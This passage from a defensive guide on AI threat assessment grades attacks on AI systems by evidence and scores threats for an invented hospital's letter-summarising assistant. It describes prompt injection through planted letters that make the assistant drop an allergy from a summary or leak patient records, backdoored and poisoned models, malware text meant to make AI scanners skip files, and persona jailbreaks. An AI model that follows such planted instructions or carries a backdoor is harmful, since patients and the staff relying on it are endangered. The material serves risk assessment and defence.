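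It helps to grade the evidence for each attack before scoring it. "Incident" below means attackers have repeatedly used the attack against real organisations. "Experiment" means researchers have made it work, but real cases are disputed or missing. "Argument" means someone has given reasons to expect it, but nobody has demonstrated it.

| Attack | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing AI accounts and access keys | Incident | Infostealers; the ShinyHunters cases |
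| Infecting packages that AI software uses | Incident | Two malicious LiteLLM releases in 2026 |
| Copying a model through its interface | Incident | Campaigns against Google and Anthropic |
| Exposing files or conversations by mistake | Incident | Samsung; 302.ai |
| Planting instructions in material a model reads | Incident, but few cases | The theft of keys from an AI supplier's evaluation sandbox |
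| Putting a backdoor in a language model through web data | Experiment | The 250-document experiment and later tests |
| Recovering personal data from a model's weights | Experiment | Researchers' attacks on open and commercial models |
| Giving a model a general secret loyalty | Argument | Forecasts; researchers have built only narrow versions |

Each grade applies to one version of an attack. Simple evasion counts as an incident because fraudsters have fooled identity checks with wigs and masks. Evasion by carefully computed changes to pixels is still mostly an experiment.

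Grades also change with new evidence. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises a September report from Google, which says the TeamPCP criminals hid text in their malware to make AI security scanners fail or skip the file. That adds a real case to the fifth row, which a year earlier would have rested mainly on researchers' demonstrations.

### What agencies and companies say they have seen

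Statements that an organisation has *not* seen an attack are useful for grading, but their exact wording matters.

| Source | What it had seen | What it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, February 2026 | Criminals reselling stolen ChatGPT accounts; employees leaking secrets by accident | Any poisoning of generative AI |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Frequent attempts by companies and researchers to copy its models | Direct attacks on leading models in 2025 by the state hacking groups and propaganda operations it tracks |
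| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Attacks on the software around models, including many that its own incident responders handled | A breakthrough in getting past the core security of leading models |

ANSSI wrote that it had not been told of any poisoning incidents, but that the risk exists. Incidents may still have happened, since a poisoned model may give bad answers for months without anyone suspecting an attack.

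Two months later, Hershkovitz called data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gave four cases. Two are researchers' work: the demonstrations on Wikipedia and LAION, and a 2018 study on models that help set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The third is the Pravda network, whose effect on models remains unproven. Only the fourth is a confirmed attack that changed a system in public use, and it was on Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. The memorandum therefore gives no reason to revise ANSSI's statement about current models.

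Google's February statement is narrower than it looks, because by "direct attack" Google evidently meant something closer to a break-in. The same report describes how APT31, a Chinese state hacking group, posed as a security researcher to get Gemini's help in planning attacks on American targets. Google's May report classifies such false personas as jailbreaks, and NIST would call the goal misuse enablement, which is an attack on an AI system.

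Later reports did not contradict the February statement, but by September they had made it less reassuring by showing that AI models do get stolen. Mitchell describes a healthcare case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then demanded a ransom. Other attackers took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Neither victim developed leading models, and Mitchell does not link either theft to a state.

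Attempts to copy models also grew. The largest campaign in Google's February report involved more than 100,000 prompts, and by September some campaigns exceeded 100 million. Google (2026) had predicted in a short post that other businesses with their own models would soon face the same threat.

### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 staff and the records of 200,000 patients. It rents a language model from an AI company, which has fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of the hospital's old clinical notes so that it writes in the hospital's style. The assistant searches patient records for doctors and summarises letters from patients, family doctors and other hospitals. It cannot send messages, change records or load anything from the web.

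The assessor follows ENISA's five steps, starting with what the system must do and what it consists of. The most important assets are the patient records, which must stay private and correct. The incoming letters, the stored conversations, the key to the rented model and the fine-tuned model also need protection. The AI company stores the fine-tuned model, which may have memorised parts of the notes. Availability matters less, as long as doctors can still read the letters and search the records themselves when the assistant fails.

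Four groups of adversaries matter most:

- **Extortion gangs** want medical records because patients and hospitals will pay to keep them private. With AI tools, such a gang should count as OC3 for digital methods.
- **Staff** may look up a neighbour out of curiosity, or see a record by accident.
- **People who write to the hospital** may have little skill, but their words go straight into the model's input. One might want a prescription that a doctor would refuse.
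- **State spies** are likely if the hospital does research.

The last group is a realistic concern. Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) reports that one group stole data from academic, medical and military institutions and searched for subjects including medical research and AI. A hospital that does little research can't ignore such intruders either, because attackers can later use the same access for disruption or extortion, as Errol Weiss, whose organisation helps health bodies share security information, told Cybersecurity Dive.

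### Scoring six threats

The hospital uses these scales. Likelihood means the chance that the threat causes harm within a year.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | A brief nuisance |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | Delays, with no lasting harm |
| 3 | 10% to 30% | Exposure of a few patients' sensitive details |
| 4 | 30% to 70% | Serious injury to one patient, or exposure of hundreds of records |
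| 5 | Over 70% | Several deaths, or exposure of most records |

The assessor first scores likelihood from real incidents.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stolen login:** a criminal uses a doctor's account to search records | 4 | 4 | 16 | Criminals steal logins routinely, and 3,000 staff give them many chances. One account opens only some of the records. |
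| **Over-wide search:** the assistant shows staff records they should not see | 5 | 3 | 15 | This needs no attacker. Each case usually affects few patients. |
| **Infected package:** malware enters through the search software | 2 | 5 | 10 | Attackers infected LiteLLM twice in 2026, but this hospital waits a week before routine updates. The malware could copy every record. |
| **Planted letter:** hidden instructions distort a summary | 2 | 4 | 8 | Anyone can send a letter, but the known attackers have mostly chosen technology companies. A summary that omits an allergy could seriously injure a patient. |
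| **Poisoned model:** a backdoor in the rented model produces dangerous advice | 1 | 5 | 5 | There is no confirmed case in a model of this kind. Bad advice could reach every ward. |
| **Recovered notes:** someone extracts a patient's details from the fine-tuned model | 1 | 3 | 3 | So far this is researchers' work. An attacker would probably recover fragments about a few people. |

The likelihoods are judgements. Incident reports supply examples, but they do not say how many hospitals a year suffer each kind of attack.

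### Rescoring with laboratory results

Another assessor might prefer to use success rates from experiments, because incident reports always lag behind attackers. Only the last three threats have suitable rates, so the other threats' scores would not change.

For the planted letter, the assessor could use the test of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. Attackers had a 57.1% chance of at least one success within 200 attempts, even with safeguards, which gives a likelihood of 4. The poisoned model gets a 5, because the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one of its triggers. The recovered notes get at least a 4, because researchers could still extract most of the personal data from a model fine-tuned on Enron's emails.

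| Threat | Score from incidents | Place | Score from experiments | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | 16 | 1 | 16 | 2= |
| Over-wide search | 15 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Infected package | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Planted letter | 8 | 4 | 16 | 2= |
| Poisoned model | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Recovered notes | 3 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

Every threat changes rank. The poisoned model rises from fifth to first, although no case has been confirmed, and the infected package drops to last despite having the clearest record of real attacks.

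The experimental ranking is misleading because researchers give themselves the access that a real attacker would have to obtain. The likelihood of harm is a product of three chances:

chance that someone tries × chance that they get access × chance that the attack then works

A laboratory success rate measures only how often an attack works once the poisoned text is in the training data. Hu and colleagues put theirs there directly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody tries to plant a suitable backdoor in the hospital's model this year, and a 5% chance that they get enough text into the training data. With a laboratory success rate of 93%, the chance of harm is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.93, or about 0.05%. The likelihood rating therefore stays at 1 despite the high laboratory success rate.

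The same calculation supports a higher score for the planted letter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody tries it persistently, with up to 200 varied letters. Access is almost certain, because the hospital has to read its post. The chance of harm is 0.20 × 1 × 0.57, or about 11%, so the likelihood rises from 2 to 3 and the score from 8 to 12. That puts the letter third, above the infected package.

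This result depends heavily on which model the hospital rents. In a different test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. At that rate, the chance of harm is 0.4%, the likelihood rating falls to 1, and the letter drops to fifth place with a score of 4. The hospital should ask its supplier for results from many attempts against the model it rents, in a task that resembles reading letters.

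Recovering notes from the fine-tuned model should stay at the bottom of the ranking, because an outsider would need a staff login to query the model, and anyone with a login could search the records directly. There are exceptions, such as a patient whose record the hospital has since deleted, or a dishonest employee of the AI company who can copy the weights.

The final order is stolen login (16), over-wide search (15), planted letter (12), infected package (10), poisoned model (5) and recovered notes (3).

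### What multiplication hides

The scores are labels for ranges, so multiplying them does not measure the actual amount of risk. A 0.5% chance of exposing all 200,000 patients' records scores 5 (1 × 5), and so does an 80% chance of briefly inconveniencing ten patients (5 × 1). The first threat would affect 1,000 patients on average and the second 8, and the harm to each patient would also be much worse in the first.

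The two cases also need different responses. The hospital can fix a frequent nuisance and check whether it goes away. It needs a plan, a backup and perhaps insurance for a rare disaster, because it will probably never see enough of them to know whether its precautions work. Many organisations therefore review every threat with an impact of 5, whatever its total score.

Small differences in the final score mean little. Multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5 gives only 14 possible scores, with none between 16 and 20 or between 20 and 25. Changing one likelihood by a point can move a threat several places in the ranking. The hospital's assessor is fairly sure that logins get stolen, but the likelihood of an infected package could reasonably be 1, 2 or 3, so its score could be 5, 10 or 15. Managers would learn more from that range than from the single score of 10.

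A single total also doesn't show how threats are connected. Checking a doctor's permissions at every search reduces the harm from overly broad search and limits what a thief can reach with a stolen login. Because it addresses both threats, this check deserves a higher priority than either threat's score suggests.

Averages cause similar trouble. Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a guide written with the French cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber, rates an attack's impact from 1 to 3 on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability, then takes the average. In its own example, an attack does severe damage to availability and reliability but little to the other two:

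(3 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2

Two "high" ratings have become a "medium". The method also leaves out any criterion that the assessor marks "not applicable", so the same attack can get different ratings depending on how the assessor fills in the form. Model theft that scores 3 for confidentiality has an impact of 3 if the assessor marks the other three criteria "not applicable". If the assessor marks them "low" instead, the average is 1.5, which rounds to 2.

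Hub France IA rates technical ease by averaging five further criteria: time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access. An attack that is easy in every respect except access scores (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 5 = 2.6, which rounds to "high", even though the attacker can't begin without access. Altering the hospital's clinical notes before fine-tuning would score this way, since it takes only a text editor once someone is inside. It is safer to show the separate ratings and base the result on the worst impact or the hardest requirement.

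Hub France IA calls its ratings generic and tells readers to adapt them to their own use. It also warns that the time an attack takes is a fragile criterion, because an attack that took a day three years ago may be much quicker now.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Before scoring threats, an assessor can use published catalogues to check that none are missing. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes MITRE ATLAS, an encyclopedia of attacks on AI. It sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that moment) and then by technique (how). Hub France IA lists 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and Google's May report uses one not on that list, command and control.

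ATLAS is most useful for breaking an attack into steps. For the planted letter, the steps might be:

1. **Reconnaissance:** learn from a press release that the hospital uses an assistant to read letters.
2. **Resource development:** write hidden instructions and test them on a similar model.
3. **Initial access:** send the letter.
4. **Execution:** the assistant reads the letter and follows the instructions.
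5. **Impact:** the summary leaves out an allergy, and a doctor relies on it.

The hospital can then look for a way to interrupt each step. It can't stop people from sending letters, but it could show allergies from the patient's record beside every summary, in a box that the model can't edit.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes shorter lists for developers. One covers ten weaknesses of machine learning in general, and another covers ten of applications built on language models. The table shows the entries closest to the hospital's threats.

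| Threat | ATLAS tactic | OWASP language-model list | OWASP machine-learning list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Credential access | None | None |
| Over-wide search | None, if accidental | Sensitive information disclosure | None |
| Planted letter | Execution | Prompt injection | Input manipulation |
| Infected package | Initial access | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| Poisoned model | Resource development | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
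| Recovered notes | Exfiltration | Sensitive information disclosure | Model inversion; membership inference |

Neither OWASP list has an entry for the hospital's highest-rated threat, a thief with a valid password. The lists concentrate on weaknesses in the AI application, which such a thief doesn't need to exploit. An assessor who used only these lists would miss the most likely attack. The language-model list does include "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it needs, and "unbounded consumption", which covers inputs that run up costs. OWASP has also published a separate document on agents, which Hub France IA mentions but does not use. The hospital would need that document if the assistant began to act on its own.

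ATLAS covers stolen credentials but barely covers accidents, because it assumes an adversary. It also mixes attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. Google's May report matches real cases to 12 ATLAS techniques, most of which involve criminals using AI models or obtaining access to them. Google lists conventional hacking methods separately, under MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK.

A hospital cannot use any of these catalogues to determine how likely an attack is there. The numbering of an OWASP list cannot replace a likelihood score because it does not reflect who would want to attack this hospital or what its assistant can access.

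### How assessments go wrong

A common mistake is to treat a lack of reports as a lack of attacks. CyberScoop reports that the China-linked group UNC6508 entered a medical research university in September 2023 and remained active there undetected until November 2025. If the university had assessed its threats in 2024, it would have recorded no such incident, even though the intruders were reading its communications. Even after the discovery, a Google engineer said, "We don't know the full extent or impact of the campaign." Investigators could not establish how the group first got in.

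Attacks on AI systems may be even harder to recognise. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* records the conclusions of 250 specialists after a crisis exercise. They noted that ordinary investigation methods may fail on AI systems, and that the word or input that triggers a weakness can be difficult to identify. A hospital whose AI assistant gave a bad summary might blame the model's usual unreliability and never look for a planted instruction.

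An assessor makes this mistake by rating a threat's likelihood as low and giving "no known incidents" as the only reason. The assessor should also record who looked for incidents, for how long, and whether they would have noticed one. If the hospital keeps no record of which letters the assistant read before each summary, the lack of known planted-letter incidents is almost no evidence that the likelihood is low.

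Assessors can also easily rely too much on sources with something to gain. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. Google has a commercial interest in calling copying theft and in saying that its defences worked. National interests can also influence what a source claims. Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry supported the project behind Hershkovitz's memorandum, which recommends treating public datasets and AI models as matters of national security.

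Such sources are still worth using, because often nobody else has the data. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw attackers steal credentials for AI applications, for instance, and investigated malware that used an AI tool already on the victim's computer. The assessor should separate what a source observed from what it concludes, and ask whether a mistake would help or hurt the source. Google's admission that attackers now copy its models on a far larger scale, for example, is more persuasive than its assurance that its defences held.

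An assessment has this problem if all the high scores come from one company's reports, or if the threats rated worst are the ones that company sells protection against. Checking each high score against a source with different interests usually exposes it. For the planted letter, the hospital could compare its supplier's test results with those from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, though that competition used older models.

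Finally, a correct rating can become wrong within six months. Suppose the hospital lets its assistant send replies and book appointments to save the secretaries hours of work. The model hasn't changed, so nobody reopens the assessment. But a planted letter could now instruct the assistant to search for other patients and send their details to the letter's author. The impact rises from 4 to 5, and the likelihood probably rises from 3 to 4 because criminals now have something to gain. The score goes from 12 to 20, which makes this the hospital's most serious threat.

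The participants in ANSSI's exercise concluded that organisations need a risk analysis for each use, not only for each model. The same rented model would get low threat scores almost everywhere if it only answered visitors' questions about parking.

Comparing the assessment with the system's current settings makes an outdated rating easy to spot. If the assistant has a tool, data source or group of users that the assessment does not mention, the scores no longer describe the system. The hospital should review the scores before it approves any such change or a new version of the model. It should also review them when attackers change, because one of its threats could move from "experiment" to "incident" within a year even if the hospital changes nothing.
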